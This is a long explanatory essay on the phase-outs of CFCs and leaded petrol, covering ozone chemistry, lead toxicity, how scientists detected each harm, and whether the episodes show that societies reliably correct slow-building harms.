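# The Phase-outs of CFCs and Leaded Fuel as Evidence For or Against Civilizational Self-Correction

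## What the two phase-outs were and what is argued from them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For about half a century, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. Leaded petrol contained tetraethyl lead, a liquid that oil companies began adding in 1923. Both products were cheap and worked well, but CFCs thinned the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light, and leaded petrol spread a nerve poison through air, dust and soil wherever people drove. Governments eventually phased out both. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, led to the end of CFC production for ordinary uses worldwide by 2010, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

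CFCs and leaded fuel both did damage that built up over years of ordinary use, with no single event to reveal it. People therefore cite the two cases when arguing about whether a civilization can catch its own mistakes. Some writers take the phase-outs as proof that societies notice slow harms and fix them. Others see decades of delay, obstruction by the companies involved and a good deal of luck.

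### Two products and one engineer

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), had a part in developing both leaded fuel and CFCs. His superior Charles Kettering, who became GM's head of research in 1920, had spent years looking for a cure for engine knock, the sharp metallic sound of fuel igniting too early in the cylinder. High-octane fuel, which resists knock, lets engineers compress the mixture of fuel and air more before it burns, so the engine gets more power or more miles from a gallon.

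Jamie Kitman's investigation for *The Nation* (2000) describes Midgley's search for an additive to stop engine knock. Iodine stopped the knock, but it was corrosive and far too expensive. Midgley then tried melted butter, camphor and aluminium chloride before reporting, on 9 December 1921, that tetraethyl lead worked. A German chemist had first made the compound in 1854, but industry had not used it because it was so deadly. *ETHYL*, Kovarik's peer-reviewed history of the additive (2005), puts the dose at two to four grams a gallon and the cost at about a penny. Kovarik adds that Midgley's group had found other additives too, and that lead was not technically the best of them.

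A few years later GM wanted a new coolant for its refrigerators, because leaks of the gases then in use, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, could poison a household. Midgley led the small team that settled on CFCs, which reached the market around 1930. CFCs react with almost nothing, so they did not burn or poison people. Manufacturers later used them as propellants in deodorant and hairspray, as solvents, and to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Kelsey Piper writes in Vox that they seemed the perfect chemical.

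Midgley's role in both inventions is partly a coincidence, but GM backed them and the chemical company DuPont made money from them. Two cases that share an inventor and firms are somewhat weaker evidence than two unrelated ones.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs were safe to use in kitchens because they are chemically stable, but that stability also made them dangerous in the upper atmosphere. Nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so over years they drift into the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and frees their chlorine.

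Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃), where the oxygen people breathe has two (O₂). NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, an explainer from the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, sets out the main cycle, which has two steps. In one, a chlorine atom reacts with an ozone molecule, leaving chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

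In the other, the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, of which there are always some about because sunlight keeps splitting oxygen and ozone molecules:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is now free again and can attack another ozone molecule. Add the two steps together and chlorine cancels out:

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

A small quantity of CFCs destroys so much ozone because the chlorine they release is a catalyst, meaning it speeds up the reaction without being used up. According to NOAA, a chlorine atom away from the poles typically destroys thousands of ozone molecules before another gas binds it, and many thousands over its whole time in the stratosphere.

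Over the poles this cycle runs slowly, because loose oxygen atoms are scarce there. A different one takes over. In late winter, reactions on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds greatly raise the amount of chlorine monoxide. Two chlorine monoxide molecules then join, sunlight splits the pair, and the freed chlorine goes back to destroying ozone without any need for loose oxygen atoms. Bromine, from related gases, takes part in a similar cycle. Since all this needs both the winter's build-up and some light, the loss comes as the sun returns, and NOAA puts the rate at up to 2 or 3 per cent of the ozone a day. The result over Antarctica is the ozone hole, which scientists define as the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units each southern spring. (A Dobson unit measures the ozone above a place; 300 of them would form a layer about 3 mm thick at ground level.)

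With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. It causes skin cancer and cataracts in people and damages most plants and animals.

### What lead does to the body

Lead involves no cycle of this kind. It is an element, so it never breaks down, and all the lead that left exhaust pipes still exists. People breathe it in or swallow it with dust, soil, water and food. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Lead poisoning* (2026), the blood carries lead to the brain, liver, kidneys and bones, which store it for years and can release it during pregnancy, exposing the fetus. Doctors measure exposure by the blood lead level, in micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL).

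Lead harms children most. They swallow more of it because they put their hands in their mouths, and they may absorb four to five times as much of a swallowed dose as adults do. Lead mimics calcium in many of the body's processes, including the signalling nerve cells use to form connections, so it is most harmful to a growing brain. Very high doses cause convulsions, coma and death. Lower doses may cause no obvious symptoms, yet they can permanently reduce a child's IQ and attention span, increase antisocial behaviour and hold back schooling. WHO knows of no safe level, and even a blood level of 3.5 µg/dL may be associated with lower intelligence and learning problems.

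In adults, lead mainly damages the heart and blood vessels. It raises blood pressure, and with it the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose estimate WHO cites, attributes more than 3.5 million deaths in 2023 to lead, mostly from cardiovascular disease. That figure covers lead from every source, including paint, pipes and battery recycling, and by then no country sold leaded petrol for cars.

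These conditions, including high blood pressure and a short attention span, can all have causes other than lead. Kitman mentions that lead poisoning was called the "aping disease" because it resembles other illnesses. A doctor who sees one inattentive child cannot tell that petrol is to blame.

### The dates

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | About 1930 | February 1923, in the US |
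| First warning | 1974 | 1922 in private, 1924–25 in public |
| First binding limit | 1978, US ban on CFC spray cans; 1987, Montreal Protocol | 1973, US federal limit |
| End of use | 2010, worldwide | 2021, in Algeria |

Several of these dates are a matter of judgment. The warning about CFCs clearly dates to 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* arguing that CFCs would release chlorine in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. The end date is less definite. It is the deadline for poorer countries, which the treaty gave more time, to stop making CFCs for ordinary uses, but the gases still leak from old refrigerators and the walls of buildings.

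*Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a UN Environment Programme press release, dates the additive's use from 1922, whereas Kovarik has it going on sale in February 1923. The warnings are harder to date, because scientists and officials raised concerns about two years before the public heard of the danger. Around 1922 scientists at several universities wrote to Midgley and Kettering about the danger, and the US Public Health Service asked whether the product might be a "serious menace to public health". Midgley replied that GM had thought about it seriously, though it had no experimental data. The public heard in October 1924, when workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey went violently insane and several died. Those men had breathed concentrated vapour, so their deaths revealed a danger to workers, but whether traces from exhaust pipes would harm everybody else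 remained in dispute. In 1926 the Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public.

The table starts from the national rule of November 1973, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 1973) ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol to 1.7 grams a gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey had banned sales of leaded petrol after the 1924 deaths, but these bans were not a lasting limit, because nearly all American petrol contained lead within a few years of the 1926 verdict.

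Accounts also differ on when the American phase-out ended. Kitman and Kovarik both give 1986, when leaded fuel had nearly disappeared. *Getting lead out of gasoline* (2025), by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, gives 1996, when leaded fuel was completely banned for road vehicles. Neither date covers small propeller aircraft, which were still burning leaded fuel when Kitman wrote.

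### What counts as self-correction

Here, a society corrects itself when it uses its own institutions to notice a harm it is causing, find the cause, stop it and repair the damage. Each of these four stages has a delay that can be calculated from dates like those above.

| Stage | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm and traces its cause | Warning lag: from first wide use to the first published warning |
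| Decision | An authority resolves to act | Response lag: from the first published warning to the first binding limit |
| Remedy | Use stops | Completion lag: from the first binding limit to the end of use |
| Repair | The damage heals or people undo it | Recovery lag: from the end of use to the return to the earlier condition |

The lags fit the stages only roughly. With lead, published warnings came before wide use, so the warning lag is negative, but several decades passed before anyone measured the harm to the general public. A recovery lag may never end if the damage is permanent. For ozone, the recovery lag is still running. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), which covers a report by NOAA and NASA, says researchers estimate that the hole will recover in the 2070s.

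Prevention, which stops a harm before it exists, is one of three things that resemble self-correction but differ from it. If the Public Health Service had kept tetraethyl lead off the market in 1922, the outcome would have been better, but it would not have shown whether a society can reverse a harm already under way. The American spray-can ban of 1978 is a borderline case because regulators acted on a theory, years before anyone knew of the ozone hole. It still counts as correction, because CFCs had been in wide use for decades and ozone over Antarctica had already begun to fall.

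Adaptation helps people live with a harm without removing its cause, so a society can adapt quite well while still causing the damage. For example, people can adapt to a thinner ozone layer by wearing sunscreen and sunglasses, and to leaded fuel by screening children's blood for lead while cars keep emitting it.

The hardest explanation to rule out is obsolescence, where a product disappears because something better or incompatible comes along and the harm ends as a side effect. Lead is a mixed case. Catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust and are ruined by lead, began to appear on many new American cars in 1975. On 10 January 1973 the EPA required refiners to offer one unleaded grade of petrol to protect the converters. On the same day it proposed lowering lead in all the other grades to protect public health, and the November rule adopted that measure. Both policies reduced the use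 of lead, but for separate reasons, and Kitman lists the converters first among the reasons for lead's removal.

This weakens lead as an example somewhat, though less than it might seem. Converters existed because the US had decided to clean up smog, another slow harm, so they too were a result of a society correcting itself. Still, not all of the fall in American lead use was a response to evidence about lead. The ozone case has no such complication. CFCs worked as well in 1987 as they had in 1930, and without the chemistry linking them to ozone loss there would have been little reason to give them up.

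### Two readings of the record

Officials have endorsed the hopeful reading. When Algeria stopped selling leaded petrol, UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, called the result a testament to "the power of multilateralism" and urged the same partners to take inspiration from it in moving to cleaner vehicles. In EPA (1996), Carol Browner, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had called the phase-out of leaded petrol "one of the great environmental achievements of all time".

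The claims about ozone go further. Georgiana Gilgallon of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to all of humanity, told Piper that the institute saw the episode as "potentially the first instance in which humanity recognized and addressed a global catastrophic risk". The institute gave its 2021 prize to Joseph Farman, whose team reported the ozone hole, Susan Solomon, whose Antarctic expeditions helped explain it, and Stephen Andersen, an American official who organised the search for substitutes. In the institute's *Future Of Life Award 2021* (2021), the British astronomer Martin Rees concludes from the episode that the world can face such threats globally, rationally and with a long view.

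Some optimists apply the case to artificial intelligence. Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode with Solomon as guest, presents the Montreal Protocol as the greatest achievement of international coordination on a global crisis and discusses what people facing "uncontrollable AI" can learn from it.

Solomon's position is more careful than others make it sound when they use it. She told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Susan Solomon*, that societies deal well with an environmental problem when it feels personal, people can perceive it, and practical solutions exist. Ozone depletion met all three conditions because people feared skin cancer, satellite pictures showed the hole, and roll-on deodorant easily replaced spray cans. She also said that "success is not guaranteed" and that people have to keep up the pressure. On this view, self-correction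 depends on features of the particular problem, which can be checked in advance for the next one.

The more pessimistic reading comes mostly from people who have studied the history. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, historians of science, argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that a small group of well-connected scientists delayed regulation by casting doubt on the evidence about a series of hazards, including tobacco smoke and ozone loss. Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, historians of public health, make a related case about the lead industry in *Deceit and Denial* (2002), drawing largely on company records. Kitman charges that the makers of leaded petrol knew it was dangerous, denied it, and gave other industries a model for hiding behind scientific uncertainty. If he is right about the last point, the lead affair made later corrections harder. According to Kovarik, fifty years passed before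 scientific, legal or regulatory challenges had any influence.

Kovarik also observes that the 1920s fight over leaded petrol was forgotten. When lawsuits over the fuel reached the courts in 1974, none of the lawyers knew that public health experts had argued for a national ban half a century earlier. When Chicago banned sales in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, though it had covered the city and state bans of the 1920s. To correct itself, a society needs to remember what it has learned, and in this case an entire profession had to learn it again.

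Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides counting from different starting dates, both of them accurate. UNEP treated August 2021 as the end of a campaign it began in 2002. News reports of the same announcement, such as East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, counted from the 1920s.

### Possible, reliable, in time

People on both sides tend to slide between three claims that need quite different evidence.

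The weakest claim argued from the phase-outs is that correction is possible. One genuine case is enough to establish it, so the CFC phase-out would suffice even if obsolescence explained the end of leaded fuel. The Environmental Defense Fund claims only this when it writes that such victories "show that change is possible", and Rees claims no more. Kitman does not dispute it either, since he reports the American phase-out of leaded fuel and the steep fall in blood lead levels that followed.

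To call correction reliable is to claim that societies usually notice and correct slow harms. Two successes cannot show this, because it depends on how many slow harms there have been and how many went unnoticed or uncorrected. Hopeful arguments about AI that cite the ozone case rely on something close to this claim. The world's success with ozone is a reason to try again, but it gives little reason to expect the same response to the next harm.

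Whether correction comes in time depends on how long it lags, how fast the damage happens and how much of it can heal. Solomon estimates that if CFC use had continued, there would have been an ozone hole over the whole planet by about 2050, and the treaty came early enough to prevent this. The ozone layer also rebuilds itself once the chlorine declines, whereas the effects of lead on a developing brain are permanent. Kitman estimates, conservatively by his account, that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposure to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. Solomon counts leaded petrol among the "near-misses" along with ozone, because many more children would have suffered had it continued. The phrase fits the children born later but is wrong for those who grew up beside busy roads in the 1960s, because no later law could undo the harm.

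## Detection: how ozone loss and lead poisoning were noticed and traced

Detection involves noticing a harm and tracing its cause, which can happen in either order. Two chemists identified the cause of ozone loss in 1974, before anyone had observed any. In 1985, other scientists found a loss far larger than the chemists had expected, in a part of the world where hardly anyone was looking for it. People knew from the start that lead was poisonous and that cars would spread it, but it took about half a century to show that ordinary people carried far more lead than their ancestors had, and enough to harm them.

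### A cause without an effect

The British scientist James Lovelock looked for CFCs in the open air because he thought they would be useful for tracking its movement, since nothing in nature produces them. He used the electron capture detector, which he had invented in 1957. A weak radioactive source inside it fills a gas with free electrons, which carry a current. Molecules containing chlorine capture the electrons and reduce the current, which allows the device to detect CFCs at a few parts in a trillion. In 1971 and 1972, he and two colleagues ran the detector aboard the research ship *Shackleton* from Britain to Antarctica and back, and found CFC-11, a common spray-can gas, all along the route. In their January 1973 paper in *Nature*, they wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". Lovelock was thinking of poisoning, and the gases are not poisonous at those concentrations.

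Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements in 1972 and wondered what happened to the gas. Mario Molina joined his laboratory the next year, and together they checked the ways the lower atmosphere removes gases. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and they do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere. Hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of water that breaks down most pollutants, does not react with them. The only remaining path was a slow drift up to the stratosphere, and Molina and Rowland calculated that the molecules would last between 40 and 150 years before ultraviolet light split them there.

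Gas that lasts so long piles up. Suppose factories release E tonnes a year and the atmosphere destroys a fraction 1/τ of its stock each year, where τ is the lifetime in years. The stock B then changes at the rate

dB/dt = E − B/τ

and stops growing only when B = Eτ. With constant emissions and a lifetime of 100 years, the stock reaches 18 per cent of its final level after 20 years and 63 per cent after a century. In 1974 most of the CFCs in the air were recent, since production had been growing fast. Molina and Rowland expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times the level of the day.

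Scientists had not yet observed any ozone loss, and their predictions kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated that, if emissions stayed constant, the eventual loss would be about 16 per cent in its 1979 report, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The estimates changed because laboratories had remeasured the speeds of many reactions, though nobody had refuted the underlying chemistry. A legislator reading the reports in order would have got the impression that the danger was going away.

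Scientists did not expect to detect ozone loss soon. They thought it would begin about 40 km up, where ozone varies little from year to year but is scarce, so the total overhead would hardly change. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on NASA's ozone satellites, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the expected fall was about 1 per cent a decade. Natural swings and instrument drift would have hidden a fall that small for ten years or more.

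### The hole over Halley Bay

Observers at Halley Bay, a British station on an Antarctic ice shelf, had measured ozone since 1956. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. If one ignores the light that air and dust scatter, the amount of ozone overhead, Ω, is

Ω = [ln(I₁/I₂)₀ − ln(I₁/I₂)] / [μ(α₁ − α₂)]

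Here I₁ and I₂ are the two brightnesses at the ground, and the subscript 0 marks their ratio above the atmosphere. α₁ and α₂ measure how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength, and μ is the length of the sunlight's path through the ozone, which is 1 when the sun is overhead. Observers could not measure the ratio above the atmosphere directly, so they plotted readings against μ as the sun moved and extended the line back to μ = 0.

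The British could calibrate their instruments in Antarctica. Joseph Farman, who ran the programme, said in *Interview of Joseph Farman* (Norton, 1999), an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, that shipping an instrument thousands of miles to compare it with the world standard would probably do it more harm than good. The Halley record was therefore independent of all other records and their errors.

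The British Antarctic Survey's ozone readings arrived in Britain on handwritten sheets, and by the late 1970s the backlog covered most of a decade. The Survey gave it to Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist with no background in meteorology. In *Jon Shanklin* (Norton, 1999), he describes typists who confused ones with sevens, and observers who wrote 980 when the dial showed 1020 or recorded station time instead of universal time. Shanklin corrected the errors he could explain and deleted the readings he could not.

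According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by Britain's research funding agency, UKRI, Shanklin thought it unlikely that spray cans or Concorde's exhaust had harmed the ozone layer. He planned to show this by comparing the latest readings with those from a decade earlier, but the two sets did not match. He worked through the rest of the backlog and found that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984, the spring ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as before.

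Instrument drift could have produced the same pattern, but the group already had a check against it. In the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin had taken a new spectrophotometer to Halley and run it alongside the old one for two weeks. The new one's prisms responded differently to cold, but the two instruments agreed once he corrected for this. Farman also compared ozone with the temperature about 15 km up. The two normally rise and fall together in the Antarctic spring, so a jump in only one suggested a bad reading.

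Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Nature* in May 1985 that average October ozone at Halley had fallen to roughly 200 Dobson units. According to the British Antarctic Survey, it had been around 300 in a normal year between 1956 and 1975. They plotted ozone alongside rising CFC levels, with the CFC axis inverted so that the two appeared to fall together.

The old figures mattered a great deal because spring ozone at Halley was already low when measurements began. Gordon Dobson, who invented the spectrophotometer, compared Halley's first year of readings with those from Spitsbergen in the Arctic. He found about 300 units at Halley in October, compared with 450 in the matching Arctic month. Strong winds circle the South Pole in winter and keep ozone-rich air out until they break up in November. Someone who started measuring in 1983 could have taken the hole for an extreme case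 of this dip. The Survey's figure for October 1996 is 149 units, about half of what Dobson found.

Even with the record, the start of the fall in ozone is hard to date. Readings at Halley were somewhat lower in the 1970s than before, but satellites showed little change between the early 1970s and 1979. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues conclude in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1988 international ozone assessment, that Antarctic ozone varies too much from year to year for firm figures on the 1970s.

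They also state that no photochemical model had predicted a change of this size. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, had blamed a habit in their field, in which modellers calculated what would happen in a single column of air at 30° north, about the latitude of Cairo, and other people took the result as an estimate for the whole globe. Such a model left out the polar night and extreme cold. Molina and Rowland's theory had correctly directed attention to CFCs, but it had also led people to look for the damage in the wrong place.

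### The satellite story

A NASA satellite had been mapping ozone over Antarctica since 1978, but three men with a ground instrument announced the hole first. The popular explanation is that NASA's software threw the low readings away. In one version, from the blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the readings sat unnoticed in the archive for years because quality-control software had marked them as errors. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed a similar story in November 1987, and statisticians passed it around as a warning about automatically rejecting outliers.

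The German mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to find out where the story came from. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), he reports that several colleagues had heard it but none could supply any facts. He also prints a letter from Richard McPeters, head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, who traced the myth to an interview on the television science programme *NOVA*. In that interview, a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing gave a wrong answer.

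The software calculated ozone by comparing reflected sunlight with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process readings far below that range, so the team set it to flag anything under 180 units as a possible error and kept the flagged data. The threshold hardly mattered until 1983. In Hartmann and colleagues' table, the lowest October value between 70 and 80 degrees south was 235 units in 1979, 212 in 1980, 206 in 1981 and 186 in 1982, all above the threshold. In 1983 the minimum dropped to 166.

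NASA's data processing, done on slow computers, was about nine months behind, so the team reached the October 1983 data only in mid-1984. (McPeters's letter gives July, and his later paper with Bhartia gives June.) By their own account, staff noticed the sudden jump in flags within hours. They ruled out a faulty satellite and looked for a ground station to compare with. The South Pole station was reporting about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. Its operators had used the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet. Halley's readings would have settled the matter, but Halley did not send its data to the world archive. In October 1984 the team received new South Pole readings, which agreed with the satellite. In December it submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August, but Farman and colleagues published first, in May.

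The two efforts could have been joined earlier. On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre to ask whether satellites could confirm values of about 200 units at Halley. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, while the Goddard centre handled the satellite data. A Wallops official replied that he had forwarded the letter to a colleague, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that it went further. Reaching Goddard would not have helped at once, because Goddard had not yet processed that month's data.

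Most of this account comes from the people whom the story embarrasses, and Farman told it differently. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017), by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, gives NASA's side. A reader's comment beneath it quotes Farman's interview for the British Library, in which he says that the software was flagging about 70 per cent of the October data and that nobody was looking at the flags. But he too says that NASA knew before his paper came out, and the conference abstract, which Gavin posted, is also hard to explain if nobody had noticed. The story is wrong in saying that NASA discarded the data or learned of the hole from the British. NASA did have the readings for most of a year without telling the public, a delay its staff attribute largely to an operator's mistake at another station.

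Gavin concludes that poor communication between separate groups slowed everybody down. In another example, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi reported unusually low ozone from Japan's Syowa station at a 1984 conference, but his results attracted little notice. Gavin thinks that NASA, the Japanese or the South Pole group would have announced the hole soon enough if Farman had not, which seems likely because four groups were measuring Antarctic ozone.

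### Tying the hole to chlorine

The 1985 paper established that ozone was disappearing but only suggested why. Hartmann and colleagues describe three explanations that competed over the next two years. The chemical theory was that chlorine from CFCs and bromine from related gases were destroying the ozone, helped by the extreme cold. The circulation theory was that spring air over Antarctica had begun to rise where it used to sink, replacing ozone-rich air from above with ozone-poor air from below. Bowman (1986) thought the satellite data pointed to some contribution from circulation. The third theory was that solar activity was increasing nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone.

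Farman's group had already argued that winds and temperatures over the station had not changed, which was evidence against a change in circulation as the cause. They thought that chlorine acted mainly by altering the balance between two nitrogen oxides, but the reactions they proposed could not explain the speed of the loss. In *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, Solomon, Garcia and colleagues (1986) started from the observation that ozone at Halley had fallen smoothly since about 1975, and only in spring. They proposed that the important reactions took place on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds.

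Normally most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere is harmless because it is bound up in two gases, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. These hardly react with each other in open air. On a cloud particle they do:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas escapes from the particle, and the first spring sunlight splits it into atoms that attack ozone. The nitric acid stays in the ice, leaving fewer nitrogen oxides in the air to bind the chlorine again. This mechanism explains why the hole appears over the coldest part of the planet.

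In August and September 1987, NASA tested the rival theories by flying a converted spy plane, the ER-2, into the ozone hole at an altitude of about 18 km. The flights, part of the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment, left from Punta Arenas in Chile. If the solar theory was right, the hole should have contained extra nitrogen oxides, but the instruments found very little. If air had been rising from below, it should have been rich in gases that come from the ground, such as nitrous oxide, but it contained low levels of them. James Anderson's instrument measured chlorine monoxide, which rose to more than a hundred times its normal level as the plane entered the hole. By mid-September ozone fell wherever chlorine monoxide rose, even in small patches along the flight path.

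In a review of the evidence, Solomon (1999) counts those measurements among the "fingerprints" that identify CFCs as the main cause. She also notes that ozone near 40 km had by then fallen by about 10 per cent, as theorists had predicted from gas chemistry in the 1970s. *Polar Ozone*, a chapter of the 1989 international assessment, acknowledged that the Antarctic observations had changed scientists' view of stratospheric chemistry.

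One of Anderson's flights with the clearest results took place on 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so they signed before anyone had published proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole. They had a thirteen-year-old theory and a large unexplained ozone loss in the place with the best long record, and they strongly suspected that the two were connected.

### Lead: finding out what was normal

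Nobody doubted the cause of the refinery deaths in October 1924, and those deaths suggested to investigators what kind of harm to look for. The Public Health Service examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio for recognisable signs of lead poisoning and found no serious cases. Some of them had been using leaded petrol for no more than a couple of years. The Service's committee warned in 1926 that conditions might be very different once the fuel came into general use, and asked for the studies to continue. For the next four decades, the companies that sold the additive paid for most of the research, and their chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, maintained that the lead he found in people was natural.

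That claim was difficult to test because lead was already everywhere. CFCs are entirely artificial, so any found in Antarctic air must have come from human activity. Lead, however, occurs naturally in the Earth's crust, and everyone has some in their blood. Measuring the blood of a thousand Americans in 1950 would have shown what level was typical, but not whether that level was natural.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist, came across lead contamination while trying to determine the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the mixture of lead isotopes in old rocks and meteorites can date them. Patterson's samples contained tiny amounts of lead, and his results made no sense until he realised that much more was getting in from the air, the water, the glassware and his own clothes and hair. He spent years eliminating this contamination and built one of the first ultra-clean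 laboratories at the California Institute of Technology, with filtered air, purified chemicals and strict rules about clothing. In 1956 he published an age of 4.55 billion years, which is still accepted.

Patterson could now measure lead in very clean samples, and he had a strong sense of how contaminated everything else was. With Mitsunobu Tatsumoto, he found much more lead near the surface of the ocean than in the depths. Water takes centuries to mix downwards, so this suggested that the lead was recent. *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, which he published in a medical journal in 1965, used the amounts of lead in rocks, soil and water to estimate how much a person would have absorbed before industry. It put the natural blood level at roughly 0.2 µg/dL. Americans at the time averaged about 20, and doctors thought that poisoning began at about 80, so a typical person seemed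 to have a comfortable margin. By Patterson's estimate, that person already had about a hundred times the natural level, and the margin was much smaller than it looked.

Patterson's estimate was indirect, and toxicologists who had spent their careers on lead did not welcome a geologist's calculation. Greenland provided a direct record, because its snow builds up in yearly layers that trap whatever is in the air. In 1969, Patterson, Masayo Murozumi and Tsaihwa Chow measured the lead in blocks of ice cut from different depths. Lead had risen more than two hundredfold since about 800 BC, most steeply after 1940. Mines and smelters account for much of the earlier increase, and the jump after 1940 fits the spread of cars.

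### Teeth and blood

Patterson had shown that people were contaminated with lead, but not that it harmed them. No one doubted that severe lead poisoning injured children, but it was unclear whether lead had also harmed children who seemed well. Blood tests were a poor way to find out, because they reflect exposure over the past month or so, and a child tested at seven might have taken in most of the lead at two.

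Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist in Boston, measured children's exposure to lead using their baby teeth, which store lead as they grow and fall out in the early school years. He and his colleagues asked more than 3,000 first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville, near Boston, for teeth, and about 70 per cent handed one in. The researchers selected children from the top and bottom tenths for lead, excluded those who did not meet their criteria, and were left with 58 children with high lead and 100 with low lead. Examiners then tested each child without knowing which group the child was in.

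The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 1979. The high-lead children had an average IQ of 102.1 and the low-lead children 106.6. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the parents' intelligence, the mother's education and other family circumstances. Teachers, who also did not know the children's lead levels, had rated 2,146 children on habits such as being easily distracted or unable to follow directions, and bad ratings were more common among children with more lead in their teeth.

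A gap of 4.5 IQ points is not noticeable in one child, but it has a large effect across a population. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70. If the average fell by 4.5 points and the spread stayed the same, about 4.5 per cent would score below 70, and the number of children with serious learning difficulties would nearly double.

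Critics reasonably pointed out that the study compared children at one moment, so it could not rule out some unmeasured difference between the families. The exclusions had also cut a large sample to a small one. In 1991 two psychologists who had been expert witnesses for companies in a lead-pollution lawsuit accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh, where he then worked, cleared him in 1992 but criticised how the paper had described the selection of children. Federal investigators also found no misconduct and asked for corrections.

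By then, other groups had followed children from birth, measuring their blood lead repeatedly, and had found losses similar to those in his study of teeth. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined the records of 1,333 children from seven such studies in four countries. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise from 10 to 20 with a loss of another 1.9. The loss per microgram was greatest at the low levels that most people had thought safe.

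Researchers still had to work out how much of a child's lead came from petrol, because paint, pipes and the solder in food cans also contained lead. The best American evidence came from a general health survey, in which government teams took blood from nearly 10,000 people across the country between 1976 and 1980. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average blood lead level fell over that period from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL, or 37 per cent. Refiners cut their use of lead by roughly half over the same period. Blood lead followed petrol lead closely from one half-year to the next, and it fell among men and women, black and white Americans, and all age groups. Canners had also begun to give up lead solder, so petrol may not explain the whole drop. But a fall this quick and widespread fits petrol better than diet or paint, because nearly everybody breathes the air near a road, whereas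 people change their diets and repaint their houses slowly and unevenly.

In an Italian experiment in the second half of the 1970s, refiners supplying the region around Turin switched to Australian lead, whose isotope mixture differs from that of the lead Italians were normally exposed to. Researchers tracked the resulting change in the isotopes in local people's blood. They concluded that petrol accounted for about a quarter of the lead in adults in Turin and a smaller share in the countryside. The American figures imply a larger share, which is plausible for a country that burned far more petrol per person. The Italian result is stronger evidence of causation because it does not depend on two trends coinciding.

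Solomon told Drollette that children's blood lead levels convinced people to get rid of leaded petrol. This is true of the American cuts in the 1980s, but it cannot be true of the 1973 limit, which came before both the survey and Needleman's study. The median level in young American children fell by 96 per cent between 1976 and 2018, according to EPA figures that Drollette cites, so the survey started just in time to record the beginning of the decline.

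### What detection needed

Both discoveries depended on a baseline, an instrument, a physical trace linking the harm to its source, and researchers whom the producers did not control.

| | Ozone | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ozone readings at Halley from 1956 | None at the time; Patterson reconstructed it from rocks, seawater and ice |
| Instrument | Dobson spectrophotometer; Lovelock's detector for CFCs | Ultra-clean laboratory |
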